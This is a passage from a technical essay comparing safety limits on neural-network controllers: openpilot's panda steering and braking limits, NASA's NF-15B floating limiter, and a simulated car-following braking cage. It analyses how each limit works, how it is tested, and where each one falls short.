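where the steering rate is in radians per second, the steering ratio is how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels, and the wheelbase is the distance between the axles. For the RAV4, with a ratio of 14.3 and a wheelbase of 2.69 metres, the table permits a jerk of 0.17 m/s³ at 5 m/s and 2.1 m/s³ at 25 m/s. The formula overstates the effect at high speed because real tyres slip; comma's own estimate for 75 mph, or 33.5 m/s, was about 2.0. The rate limit halves between the two speeds,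 but the effect of a given steering rate grows 25-fold, so the table was about twelve times as strict in town as on the motorway.

comma changed how it limits steering when it added support for newer Teslas in June 2025. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, the new code applies the same maximum sideways acceleration and jerk at every speed, which allows "capable and smooth steering at all speeds". Under the formula above, a constant jerk limit permits a steering rate 25 times as fast at 5 m/s as at 25 m/s, so the network has much more freedom in slow turns. But the limit now relies on a description of how the car responds to steering, and it depends much more on the speed reading than before.

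According to the release notes, the RAV4, Fords and Nissans would soon move to the same method. *openpilot 0.11* reports that comma instead switched RAV4s with Toyota's second-generation driver-assistance package, and Toyotas that authenticate their control messages, to torque control to improve their steering. The 2024 speed table is therefore out of date for those cars. Better steering did not require more context in the cage in this case, because torque commands can work with a constant maximum and a rate limit.

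The same release gives a small example of how dynamic limits add complexity. A curved bar on openpilot's screen shows how close the steering is to its limit, which helps a driver anticipate when the car will not make a bend. For torque control, the software calculates the bar's value by dividing the current torque by a known maximum. For angle control, the maximum changes with speed, so comma had to estimate the value from the car's sideways acceleration.

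### Why doing nothing counts as safe

When the panda blocks a command, it can send nothing in its place, because a person is ready to drive. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* sets out the principle that at Level 2, doing nothing is always a safe option, and the driver must never rely on the car to take or continue an action. The driver may rely on the car only to avoid certain actions, such as jerking the wheel or continuing to act after the driver has braked.

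Using the driver as backup greatly reduces the information the cage needs. A driverless car that loses its steering command in a bend needs a backup that can detect the bend. In openpilot the driver is that backup, so the limits only have to give the driver time to act. They slow down the worst possible command, which makes the resulting hazard easier for the driver to control and can lower its ASIL.

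Under comma's 2018 requirements, if the steering torque disappeared in the middle of a turn, the driver had to have at least one second before the car strayed far from its path, for example by crossing a lane line. If a car is taking a bend with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² and the steering suddenly straightens, the car is one metre outside its intended path after one second. Lower sideways acceleration leaves more time, so a limit on how hard openpilot may corner also limits how quickly the car leaves its path when openpilot stops steering.

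The limits give the driver little time to react, and the distance the car moves sideways grows with the square of the time elapsed. At the constant 2.5 m/s² calculated above, the car has moved 0.3 metres after half a second, one metre after 0.9 seconds, and four metres, more than the width of a lane, after 1.8 seconds. A driver with hands on the wheel may well feel the movement and correct it within the first second, but one who is reading a message probably won't. *Safety* calls an alert driver necessary but not sufficient. It supports the limits with standards and tests but gives no figures on how often drivers react in time.

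That makes driver monitoring an essential part of the argument, and the monitoring uses a neural network. The network uses images from a driver-facing camera to estimate, among other things, where the driver is looking and whether the driver is holding a phone. It runs on the main processor, outside the panda. The claim that functional safety does not depend on the neural network is therefore true of the driving network and the panda's limits, but those limits are sufficient only with the driver monitoring, which does depend on a neural network. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* partly concedes this when it tells users to leave the monitoring alone and calls safety as a whole "holistic".

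Driver monitoring, like a cage, has to balance missed dangers against unnecessary interventions. In 2026 comma trained a new monitoring network to recognise phone use better, using labels from a large vision-language model. It compared the same 71 devices before and after the change and reported a significant drop in phone use while openpilot was engaged. The period after the change lasted only 20 days, and comma measured phone use with the new network, so both figures leave out any phone use the network missed. The same release let drivers turn their heads further in the direction of a turn without an alert, which removed about 7% of all alerts.

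### What the limits do not prevent

A command can comply with every limit and still cause a crash if the driver doesn't respond. The panda limits how hard the car can brake and accelerate, but has no rule that requires braking. If the network overlooks a stationary lorry, the panda always accepts a command of zero. At 25 m/s, a car braking at the 3.5 m/s² cap takes 89 metres to stop. Once the lorry is closer than that, the strongest permitted braking can't stop the car in time, and avoiding the collision takes a driver or another system that can brake harder. A minimum-braking rule could also require more braking than the cap allows. The same conflict arises with limits computed from a model of the car's motion.

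The acceleration limit has the same weakness. A car ten metres behind a lorry and travelling at the same speed may still accelerate at 2 m/s², and if the lorry's speed doesn't change, the car reaches it in 3.2 seconds. The time headway or distance to the lorry would reveal the danger, but the acceleration limit uses neither. The limit is set so that a driver who is watching has time to brake.

Gentle steering errors are harder to notice. With a tenth of the sideways acceleration calculated earlier, the car takes 2.8 seconds instead of 0.9 to move one metre. The driver has three times as long to respond, but no jerk of the wheel to alert them. The panda has no information about the lane, so it can't distinguish this drift from steering through an ordinary bend.

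The car's original equipment can provide some protection. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, supported Teslas keep their factory automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. The guide *opendbc* lists automatic emergency braking among comma's own longer-term goals. This function would need to detect obstacles and judge distances, so comma would have to verify the software for this to a higher standard than it now requires of openpilot's perception.

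### When the speed reading is wrong

A limit that depends on speed is only as reliable as the speed reading it receives. Because turning the wheels of a nearly stationary car takes a lot of force, many power steering units allow torque at parking speeds that would be extreme on a motorway. Comma has warned experimenters that if a steering unit receives a false low speed, it can turn the wheel so fast that the car leaves the road or rolls over before even an attentive driver can react. During a test with a Prius on a closed airstrip, comma's tester expected the car to flip.

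In this failure, the unit's program works as designed and its table may contain the right numbers, but the program looks up the limit for the wrong situation. The limit no longer gives the driver enough time to react, so even an attentive driver, on whom the rest of openpilot's safety depends, is not an adequate backup. The company also argued that no safety code outside the steering unit could make such an arrangement safe. That code would have to rely on the steering-angle sensor, which was not designed for that purpose, and comma said that such sensors often glitch.

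A false speed reading can do more harm when the limit depends more strongly on speed. It has no effect on a constant torque limit. In the 2024 Toyota table, the loosest limit was only twice the strictest. If the code had applied the low-speed limit at 75 mph, comma estimated, the permitted jerk would have risen from about 2 m/s³ to about 4, and the steering unit's own limits would have kept the actual jerk lower. A rule that holds the permitted jerk constant at every speed gives the network more freedom in town, but it also makes a false reading more dangerous on the motorway, because its steering limit varies much more with speed. If the reading is 5 m/s when the car is travelling at 25 m/s, the rule permits a steering rate 25 times too high.

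A fixed limit on the steering rate would bound the effect of this error, but it would slow the steering in tight, low-speed turns. Comparing two speed readings can also help. The safety tests for Fords include one speed message from the brake system and another from the computer that controls the engine and transmission. If the two disagree, the code can stop sending commands, though two messages based on the same faulty sensor would still agree. In 2026 comma also began to detect invalid wheel-speed sensors on Toyotas.

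### How comma tests the safety code

The safety code is small and conventional enough to check with methods that work poorly on neural networks. It is written in C, and comma checks it against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that prohibits error-prone uses of the language. According to *opendbc* in July 2026, automatic tools search the code for errors, and the compiler treats warnings as errors. Separate tests cover each supported car variant, and together they must run every line of the safety code.

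A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so full line coverage does not guarantee good tests. For this reason, comma also uses mutation testing, in which a program introduces a deliberate mistake into the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they do not catch that mistake. *openpilot 0.11* reports that a new tool shortened this from 45 minutes to 30 seconds, so developers can now repeat it after every small change.

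Simple limits are easier to test. Each safety check compares a value with a threshold, so testers need to try only values near that threshold. For an acceleration limit of 2 m/s², they might try 1.99, 2 and 2.01. Switching to this approach cut the running time of comma's safety tests by 31%. A speed-dependent limit needs more test cases, because the threshold has to be right at several speeds and between them.

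Other tests run the code together with the hardware. In April 2024, comma kept ten devices in a "testing closet", where they continuously replayed recorded drives, according to *openpilot Documentation*. Developers also replay drives from users' cars to find cases where the panda and the main processor disagree. Before each release, comma tests the system in vehicles.

All of this can confirm that the panda enforces a limit of 2 m/s², but not that 2 m/s² is the right limit. To check that, comma uses injection tests, in which engineers send extreme commands to a car and observe whether a driver can cope. Ordinary driving is a poor substitute because, as the company has pointed out, ten uneventful miles don't show whether a system fails catastrophically every thousand miles or every million.

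The tests also apply only to unmodified code. Anyone can publish a modified version of openpilot, called a fork. *Safety* forbids forks from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive commands. A fork that changes the panda's safety code may not use the openpilot trademark and must keep the full test suite, pass every test and add tests for its changes. Developers who break these rules, and people who use their forks, are banned from comma's servers, but the ban does not remove the modified code from their cars.

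## NASA's F-15: a limit that follows the neural network's own signal

NASA engineers working on a modified F-15 fighter built a moving limit that followed the neural network's recent commands, so it didn't need a speed measurement. A command could grow large if it grew slowly, but a sudden large change hit the limit.

The aircraft, an NF-15B with tail number 837, flew from NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California as part of the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which aimed to help pilots control damaged aircraft. Crews have landed badly damaged aircraft before, but Bomben, Smolka and colleagues credit this mostly to very skilled and very lucky pilots (*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*). In 2006 the team let the programme's second-generation network learn in flight.

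### A network that learned in flight

The NF-15B had no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. Flight computers with four redundant channels read the stick and pedals, worked out how the aircraft should rotate, and used a simplified aerodynamic model to calculate the surface positions that would produce that rotation. If a surface jammed, the model was wrong and the aircraft didn't respond as calculated. An ordinary feedback loop corrected some of the error, and three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, learned to correct more of it.

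Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the feedback errors. Its output was a correction in degrees per second squared, which the flight computers added to the rotational acceleration they were already commanding. A learning rule adjusted the weights 80 times a second to reduce the remaining error. Engineers can test a network with fixed weights before it flies, but these weights changed during the flight, so engineers could not test in advance the ones in use by the end.

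The team tested the networks with two kinds of simulated damage. In one, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then produced half the usual pitching force and a strong roll. The other involved the canards, small wings ahead of the main wing. Software changed how they responded to the angle of attack, making the aircraft less stable in pitch.

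The networks ran on a single extra processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain that this kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk. The redundant flight computers ran the control laws, which turn the pilot's inputs into surface commands, and enforced the limits on the networks. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* reports that the team held the flight computers' software to Class A, which is stricter than the Class B used for the network software. The more trusted computers checked commands from the less trusted one, as openpilot's panda does.

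### The feared failure

The worst fault that Larson and colleagues considered was a "hardover", a false command that moves a control surface rapidly to an extreme position and holds it there. A hardware fault, a programming error or bad learning could cause one. With a single processor, there was no second result to compare the command with.

A hardover could injure the pilot or break the airframe. Engineers measure the acceleration a pilot feels in g, where 1 g is the pull of gravity. Normal acceleration acts along the line from the pilot's head to the seat and is 1 g in level flight, while lateral acceleration acts sideways. The pilots required that, during any jolt from a disengagement, lateral acceleration stay within 0.5 g and normal acceleration within 2 g of their values in trimmed flight, the steady state in which the forces on the aircraft balance. From level flight, this allows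 a normal acceleration of up to 3 g. The engineers also required that structural loads stay below 80% of what the airframe's designers had allowed for.

Unlike openpilot, the NF-15B's computers could not disengage by ceasing to send commands, because the control surfaces always need commands, even with a pilot at the stick. Instead, they switched to conventional control laws that ran on the redundant flight computers and did not use the neural networks.

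### Fixed limits on the aircraft's motion

The first monitor used fixed limits on the aircraft's state. NASA called it Pick-a-Limit because the pilot chose between two sets of limits. The narrower set allowed up to 2.1 g of normal acceleration, 0.5 g of lateral acceleration and a roll rate of 75 degrees per second. The wider set allowed up to 5 g, 1 g and 300 degrees per second. Both sets also limited angle of attack, speed, altitude and other quantities. If any value went outside its range, the monitor disengaged the networks.

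The wider set was necessary because the test flights included turns at 3 g and 4 g, which would have tripped a limit of 2.1 g. But a monitor that allows a deliberate 4 g turn can't react to a fault until the aircraft exceeds 4 g.

Larson and colleagues tested the monitor, presumably in the simulator, by inserting a nose-up hardover. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. (Their table of limits gives 5 g for the wider set, and they don't explain why the monitor acted at 6 g.) When they inserted a hardover in roll, the monitor never disengaged the network, because the lateral acceleration didn't reach its limit. In the wider set that limit was twice what the pilots would accept, so a sideways jolt could be unacceptable without tripping the monitor. The team judged both results unacceptable.

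The monitor acted late because acceleration is one of the last things a bad command changes. The aircraft first starts to rotate, the rotation increases the angle of attack, and the wing then produces more lift, which the pilot feels as g. When the monitor acted at 6 g, the nose was still swinging upward, and the control surfaces needed time to stop it. A lower threshold would have helped, but it would also have ruled out some of the planned manoeuvres.

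### How the floating limiter works

The replacement had to distinguish a hardover from a useful correction. Size alone was not a reliable way to do this, because a damaged aircraft may need a large correction for the rest of the flight. In an example from Bomben and colleagues, the left stabilator froze four degrees from its normal position, and the control system kept the aircraft level by moving the right stabilator another three degrees and each aileron more than five and a half degrees. Such a correction is large and sustained, like a hardover, but it can happen gradually.

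The floating limiter therefore surrounds each network command with a band that can move only slowly. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, a West Virginia University report for NASA, define its edges as

upper(n) = min(s(n) + Δ, upper(n−1) + R × dt)

lower(n) = max(s(n) − Δ, lower(n−1) − R × dt)

where s(n) is the command at time step n, Δ is the distance the limiter tries to keep between the command and each edge, R is the fastest rate at which an edge may move outward, and dt is the length of a time step. (The report prints the upper edge's previous value in the second formula, apparently by mistake.)

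As long as the command stays between the edges, it can change as fast as the actuators can follow. If it moves steadily in one direction at less than R, the band moves with it. If it moves faster than R for long enough, it reaches an edge, and the limiter clamps it there. From then on, the command can move further in that direction only as fast as the edge moves. The limiter therefore works like the rate limits in openpilot, but only once the command has reached an edge.

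When clamping begins, the flight computers also signal the network to stop learning. Otherwise, the network could push its command further past the limit to correct an error that the clamp creates. A persistence counter starts at the same time and measures how long the command stays at the edge of the band. If the command moves back inside the band in time, the counter resets to zero and the network continues operating. If not, the flight computers disengage the network. The counter prevents a brief spike from ending the test.

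A range limit sets a constant maximum on the command. It catches commands that grow too slowly to reach the edge of the band. In the NASA version, a command that exceeds this limit immediately disengages the network.

Larson and colleagues published the settings. For a stabilator frozen at its normal position they were:

| Setting | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Δ, distance from command to edge | 52 deg/s² | 200 deg/s² |
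| R before the simulated failure | 1 deg/s² per second | 1 deg/s² per second |
| R for three seconds after the failure | 50 deg/s² per second | 150 deg/s² per second |
| R after that | 90 deg/s² per second | 500 deg/s² per second |
| Range limit | 300 deg/s² | 775 deg/s² |
| Time at the edge before disengagement | 0.10 s | 0.25 s |

R changes over time because the network has little to correct until the aircraft suffers a failure. Until then, the band hardly moves, so it works almost like a static limit. After the failure, the band has to follow the network's signal as the network learns.

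The engineers also chose R according to the type and size of the failure. With a stabilator frozen four degrees from normal, the roll band could move at 430 or more. With one set of canard failures, the pitch band could move at only 1. This dependence on the failure is a weakness outside a test programme. According to Bomben and colleagues, an advantage of the network was that it needed no information about the nature or extent of the damage, but setting its limiter required that information. The engineers had it because they had chosen the failure themselves. In a real accident, other software would have to identify the damage first, or one compromise setting would have to serve for every kind of damage.

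### A numerical trace

Suppose the left stabilator froze at its normal position more than three seconds ago, the pitch command is zero, and the limiter runs 80 times a second. The upper edge is then at 52 deg/s² and can rise by 90 × 0.0125 = 1.125 deg/s² per step. A fault then makes the network's command jump to 250 deg/s² and stay there.

| Time after the fault | Network's command (deg/s²) | Upper edge (deg/s²) | Command passed on (deg/s²) |
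|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| 0.0125 s | 250 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| 0.05 s | 250 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 0.10 s | 250 | 61.0 | 61.0, then disengagement |

If the aircraft followed the command exactly, it would be pitching up at about 5.7 degrees per second when the network disengaged. Without the clamp, it would have reached 25 degrees per second in the same tenth of a second, and its pitch rate would have kept rising until another monitor reacted. A real aircraft responds more slowly in both cases because its actuators take time to move.

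The trace assumes the limiter uses the clamped command for s. If it used the raw value of 250, the formula would put the lower edge at 198, far above the upper edge, so no value could satisfy both limits.

Suppose instead that the network is compensating for the frozen surface and its command rises by 60 deg/s² each second until it reaches 200. The band can move by up to 90 deg/s² each second, so its upper edge stays 52 above the command. The command reaches 200 after 3.3 seconds without being clamped, whereas a static limit of 52 would have stopped it in less than one second. A quick movement from 0 to 40 and back also passes unchanged because it never leaves the band.

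### What produced the improvement

With the floating limiter, the hardover that had reached 10.5 g peaked at about 2.3 g. Larson and colleagues do not say whether this is the total acceleration or the change from trimmed flight, but it is probably the total. In two similar simulations that started from level flight at 1 g, the total peaked at about 2.5 g. A change of 2.3 g would also have exceeded the pilots' 2 g limit, whereas a total of 2.3 g is a change of only 1.3 g from level flight.

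The two monitors differ both in what they limit and in whether the limits move. The fixed limits applied to the aircraft's response, so the full false command reached the control laws until those limits tripped. The floating limiter restricted the command itself, before the aircraft had responded, and its band moved. The improvement from 10.5 to 2.3 g is therefore not evidence that moving limits protect better than static ones.

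Larson and colleagues do not compare the floating limiter with a static limit on the same command, which would have been a fairer comparison. In the trace above, a static limit of 52 with the same persistence counter would have done slightly better against the hardover, because the moving limit let the command rise to 61. Nearly all the protection comes from clamping the command early. Moving the limit gives the network more freedom, since a slowly changing pitch command can reach 300 deg/s² rather than 52, and a roll command can reach 775 rather than 200.

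The simulations of structural loads had a cleaner design because they compared the same fault with and without the floating limiter. The engineers simulated the manoeuvres planned for the flights, such as rolls and 4 g turns, and repeated each one with a hardover inserted half a second later each time. A 20-second manoeuvre therefore produced 40 runs.

In one published case, the canards were destabilising the aircraft when the hardover occurred. The limiter reduced the peak normal acceleration from 11 g to about 2.5 g and the peak lateral acceleration from 2.5 g to less than 0.25 g. Some loads on the forward fuselage reached more than twice the design limit without the limiter, but stayed well below the 80% threshold with it. In a case with a frozen stabilator, the limiter reduced the peak acceleration from 8.5 g to about 2.5 g. If a simulated hardover exceeded the threshold, the team flew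 that condition only if further runs with recorded pilot inputs brought the loads down.

A more direct way to protect the airframe would be to calculate the loads on board and limit them. Bomben and colleagues tried to install an onboard model that predicted 45 loads at 20 points on the aircraft, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. In retrospect, they also thought the model was not accurate enough. They kept adjusting its limits after comparing them with flight measurements, and if the model had been on board, each adjustment would have required new flight software and another round of testing. The floating limiter needs only the network's command, the previous band and a few constants.

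### The university's larger scheme

The West Virginia team had started with a much more elaborate monitor. It calculated limits for each signal from the signal's own recent statistics:

limits = average ± (b × standard deviation + bias)

where b and the bias are constants. Each signal had two pairs of limits, with a larger b for the outer pair. If a signal crossed the inner, cautionary pair often enough within a short period, the monitor ended the simulated damage but left the network on. Crossing the outer pair returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. For a few moments after the damage began, the monitor widened the limits, so that the expected disturbance would not end the test at once.

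Because statistical limits adapt to the signal, a fault that develops gradually can widen the limits meant to catch it. Suppose the average is 10, the standard deviation is 2, b is 3 and the bias is 1. The limits are then 3 and 17. If the signal becomes erratic and its standard deviation rises to 6, the limits widen to −9 and 29. The simplified limiter avoids this widening because its Δ is constant.

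The team considered 36 signals connected with the network and its performance. Half described the tracking error, the difference between the rotation the pilot had asked for and the rotation the aircraft achieved. The rest described the network's outputs, its weights and how fast those weights were changing. After discussions with their NASA contact, the researchers cut the list to six: the tracking error and the network's output for each of the three axes. They also replaced the statistical limits with the formulas above and the two levels with one. They wanted to make the scheme simpler and easier to validate.

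The cut lost useful information, because Napolitano and colleagues had found in extensive simulations that none of the signals was redundant. One simulated failure showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, and for another the reverse was true. They argued that the six remaining signals would still reflect abnormal situations, though possibly later. Tighter settings could recover the lost time but would cause more false alarms. With only one level of limits, the scheme also could no longer end the simulated damage while keeping the network engaged.

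The university's demonstration illustrates the false-alarm problem. Fifteen seconds into a simulated flight, the program released a jammed stabilator. Within 0.4 seconds, the limiter had flagged both the roll error and the network's roll command, although the network had not failed and was reacting to an abrupt change in the aircraft, as designed. The researchers had tuned the limiter's settings only for the demonstration, so the result is weak evidence of how often the NASA version would trip.

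### Trips during useful adaptation

NASA's engineers met the same problem in their load simulations. Larson and colleagues write that in a few cases the floating limiter was "too efficient" and disengaged the network within a few time steps of engagement, or partway through a manoeuvre. This usually happened in pitch and with the most severe simulated damage. A pilot most needs the network's help in those conditions, when its commands also have to change most.

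The engineers avoided the problem by replacing the scripted stick movements in the simulation with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the damage. This was reasonable for predicting flight behaviour, but it means the limiter's low rate of false trips depends partly on how the pilot flies. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot must pull the stick back no faster than the band can move to avoid running into the limiter. They considered this a fair compromise because the pilot could still fly ordinary test manoeuvres, such as progressively tighter turns.

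Bomben and colleagues report that in flight the limiter caused no nuisance trips with normal piloting technique, but disengaged the system a few times during aggressive flying. Bosworth likewise attributes the only safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore provide evidence about whether the limiter intervenes unnecessarily, but not about whether it misses dangers. The evidence that it can contain a hardover comes from simulation.

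Disengagement also restricted the experiment. The team did not fly with a stabilator frozen more than four degrees from normal, because a sudden return to the conventional control laws would then have caused too large a jolt. Turbulence from another aircraft could trigger such a return even without a network fault.

The harm from an unnecessary trip depends on how much the network was helping. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) compares pilots' ratings, from 1 (best) to 10, for holding a precise position beside another aircraft with the left stabilator frozen. The average was 4 without a network, 5 with the network from 2006 and 3 with an improved version. For this task, then, losing the network would have worsened the average rating only with the improved version.

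The improved network also issued much larger roll corrections than the old one. A static limit fitted closely to the old network's commands might have blocked the corrections that made the new one better. This is a good argument for the extra room that a moving band provides. A wider static limit could have provided that room too, but it would have let a larger hardover through.

### Slow drift inside the band

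Because the band moves with the network's command, it can follow a faulty command too. With the pitch settings used in the trace, a command that starts at zero and rises steadily at less than about 109 deg/s² per second reaches the range limit of 300 deg/s² before it reaches the edge of the band. A fault that takes three seconds to build up to that limit would therefore pass unclamped until the range limit disengaged the network. By then the command would be almost five times the largest that got through in the hardover trace. A slow fault gives the pilot and the feedback loop more time to oppose it, and the fixed limits on the aircraft's motion are another check. But the simulations that Larson and colleagues describe used sudden hardovers, so they do not show how well these defences work against a gradual fault.

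The NF-15B's network did drift in flight, although in a different way. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, tested it with canards that destabilised the aircraft. Adaptation helped a great deal at first, and in one of the more severe cases it raised the phase margin, a measure of how much delay a feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 to 46 degrees. But the weights did not clearly settle, and they kept changing when the pilot repeated a test in which the stick moves back and forth at increasing speed. The network was making the aircraft respond more and more strongly to errors, which reduced its safety margin against fast vibrations and could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe.

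The floating limiter is poorly suited to catching this. It checks the size and speed of the network's commands, but the danger came from how strongly those commands responded to errors. While the errors are small, even an overly strong response produces small commands, which stay inside the band, where the limiter doesn't slow them. By the time the commands are large enough to reach an edge of the band, the aircraft may already be oscillating.

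In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe another problem that came from the network's weights. With a frozen stabilator and the network on, one pilot began to rock the aircraft from side to side while trying to correct its position, and rated its sideways handling at 7 in two of three tests. The researchers traced most of the unusual roll response to a single weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. A different weight could have cancelled the effect, but it barely changed because the roll errors fell below a threshold the designers had set to stop the network from learning from trivial errors.

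The engineers had also placed static limits on the weights, and these restrained the drift. During the repeated stick test, one of the pitch weights reached its limit of −0.5. It also reached that limit in the tests with a frozen stabilator, where Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a looser limit might have let the network track the pilot's pitch commands better.

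## Car following in simulation with a braking limit set by distance and closing speed

In 2019 Kuutti and colleagues, from the University of Surrey and Jaguar Land Rover, tested a cage that sets a minimum amount of braking according to the distance to the car ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. They ran the tests in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. Unlike openpilot's limits and the NF-15B's floating limiter, this cage uses information about the world outside the vehicle.

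### Two networks that imitated the simulator's driver

CarMaker includes a rule-based driver model called IPG Driver. The researchers set it to follow another car at a time headway of two seconds, recorded about two hours of its driving, and trained neural networks to reproduce its pedal commands, a method called imitation learning. The networks received the headway, the relative speed of the two cars, and their own car's speed and acceleration. They returned one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and did not steer.

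The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 units each and about 5,400 parameters. The shallow network had one hidden layer of ten units and about 60 parameters. The team left the shallow network untuned because a cage has to intervene more often when the controller is unsafe.

In the training drives, the road was always dry, and the lead car drove at 17 to 30 m/s and never accelerated or braked at more than 2 m/s². In the tests, the lead car drove at up to 40 m/s, and about once an hour it made an emergency stop manoeuvre, braking at 3 to 6 m/s² (though it never slowed below 17 m/s). Every five minutes the simulator also set a new friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0. The coefficient determines how hard a car can brake before its tyres slide, which is roughly 9.8 m/s² at 1.0 and 3.9 m/s² at 0.4. Neither network received the coefficient as an input.

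Four configurations drove for ten hours each: the deep network with the cage, the shallow network with and without it, and a version of the shallow network retrained on the cage's interventions.

### The minimum-braking rules

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) gives the cage's formulas in full. Braking ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). TH is time headway and TTC is time to collision, both in seconds. Each band includes its upper limit.

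| Time headway | Minimum braking, b_TH | Time to collision | Minimum braking, b_TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6 | 0 | Above 2.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | 1 − 0.5 × TH | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.25 − 0.5 × TTC |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.5 − TH | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2 − TTC |
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 1.0 or less | 1 |

The braking that reaches the car is the largest of three values:

b = max(b_TH, b_TTC, b_net)

where b_net is the braking the network has commanded. The cage can therefore add braking but never reduce it.

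Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres behind another car, and closing at 10 m/s. Its headway is 20/25 = 0.8 seconds, which requires braking of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Its time to collision is 20/10 = 2 seconds, which requires braking of only 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. The cage enforces the larger value, so it raises a network command of 0.3 to 0.7 and leaves a command of 0.9 unchanged.

On the network's scale, where braking is negative, this is a dynamic bound with only an upper limit. When the rules require braking b, the highest permitted command is −b. When neither rule requires braking, the limit must be 1, because a limit of 0 would block the throttle even on an empty road.

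The headway rule requires no braking just above 1.6 seconds, but at 1.6 seconds it requires 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The permitted command therefore jumps from full throttle to light braking within a hundredth of a second of headway, which is 25 centimetres at 25 m/s. Distance-sensor noise of that size could switch the brakes on and off repeatedly unless the rule released them only at a higher headway, such as 1.7 seconds. The braking required by the time-to-collision rule rises smoothly from zero, but that rule also cuts the permitted throttle from full to none as soon as it applies.

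The printed rules also omit a check that the time-to-collision formula needs. *SAINT-ACC* (2021), a paper on learned cruise control, points out that time to collision is valid only when the follower is faster than the car ahead. If the car ahead is pulling away, dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a negative number, which is less than 1.0, so the rule as printed would require full braking. At equal speeds the program would divide by zero. The researchers' program presumably handled both cases, since the deep network drove for ten hours without an intervention. Even so, a cage of a few lines needs careful testing once it depends on a measured state.

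### What each measure adds

*Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) associates time to collision with a prediction that both cars will keep their current speeds, and headway with a prediction that the car ahead will suddenly stop where it is. Headway is therefore the more pessimistic measure. It also has to allow for reaction time, which the paper puts at about one second for an average person.

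Time to collision gives no warning when two cars drive close together at the same speed, but it is useful when a car approaches much slower traffic. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary lorry 50 metres away has a headway and a time to collision of two seconds. At that distance, the headway rule requires no braking, while the time-to-collision rule requires a braking value of 0.25. At 25 metres, the headway rule requires 0.5 and the time-to-collision rule requires full braking.

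With these thresholds, however, the second rule can require more braking than the headway rule only if the following car is more than twice as fast as the car ahead. Otherwise, time to collision is at least twice the headway, and for such values the table always requires more braking under the headway rule.

The lead car never drove slower than 17 m/s, and the highest relative speed while the cage guarded the shallow network was 13.5 m/s. The time-to-collision rule therefore never determined how hard the car had to brake, and a cage with only the headway rule would have produced the same commands. The case for measuring closing speed depends on the argument about slow and stationary traffic, which the tests did not include.

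### What happened in ten hours of driving

| Driver | Lowest headway | Average headway | Highest relative speed | Crashes | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPG Driver | 1.05 s | 2.55 s | 13.9 m/s | 0 | No cage |
| Deep network, with cage | 1.74 s | 1.99 s | 8.9 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow network, with cage | 0.78 s | 1.88 s | 13.5 m/s | 0 | 360 |
| Shallow network, no cage | 0 s | 1.88 s | 20.9 m/s | 6 | No cage |

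In ordinary driving, both networks kept close to the two-second target, even on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.55, and the cage did not intervene. The shallow network failed in emergencies. In one published case, the lead car braked at 5 m/s² on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9. The shallow network began to slow down, then encountered a combination of inputs absent from its training data and accelerated until it hit the car ahead. With the cage in place, the cage applied the brakes, the gap widened again, and the network resumed control.

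The 360 interventions lasted 0.04 seconds each, for a total of 14.4 seconds, or 0.04% of the ten hours. The shallow network's average headway was the same to two decimal places with and without the cage, so the cage had almost no effect on normal driving. Keeping the car far behind all traffic would also have prevented the crashes, but it would have raised that average.

The deep network never triggered the cage because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, and the rule begins at 1.6. Kuutti and colleagues present this as evidence that the cage avoids unnecessary interventions. It is good evidence for a network that keeps its distance, but the cage might intervene unnecessarily when a driver follows more closely. IPG Driver, which served as the teacher, also had no crashes, but at its lowest headway of 1.05 seconds the cage would have required braking of at least 0.48. If IPG Driver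 was braking less than that at the time, the cage would have overridden it even though it was not about to crash.

It is also unclear how many of the shallow network's 360 interventions were necessary. Finding out requires running each situation twice, once with the cage and once without. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) made this comparison for a learned controller at a simulated junction. Without the filter, the controller caused collisions in 4 of 100 test cases with three vehicles, 12 of 100 with four and 15 of 100 with five. The filter prevented all of these collisions but also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

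### Why no useful static limit could prevent these crashes

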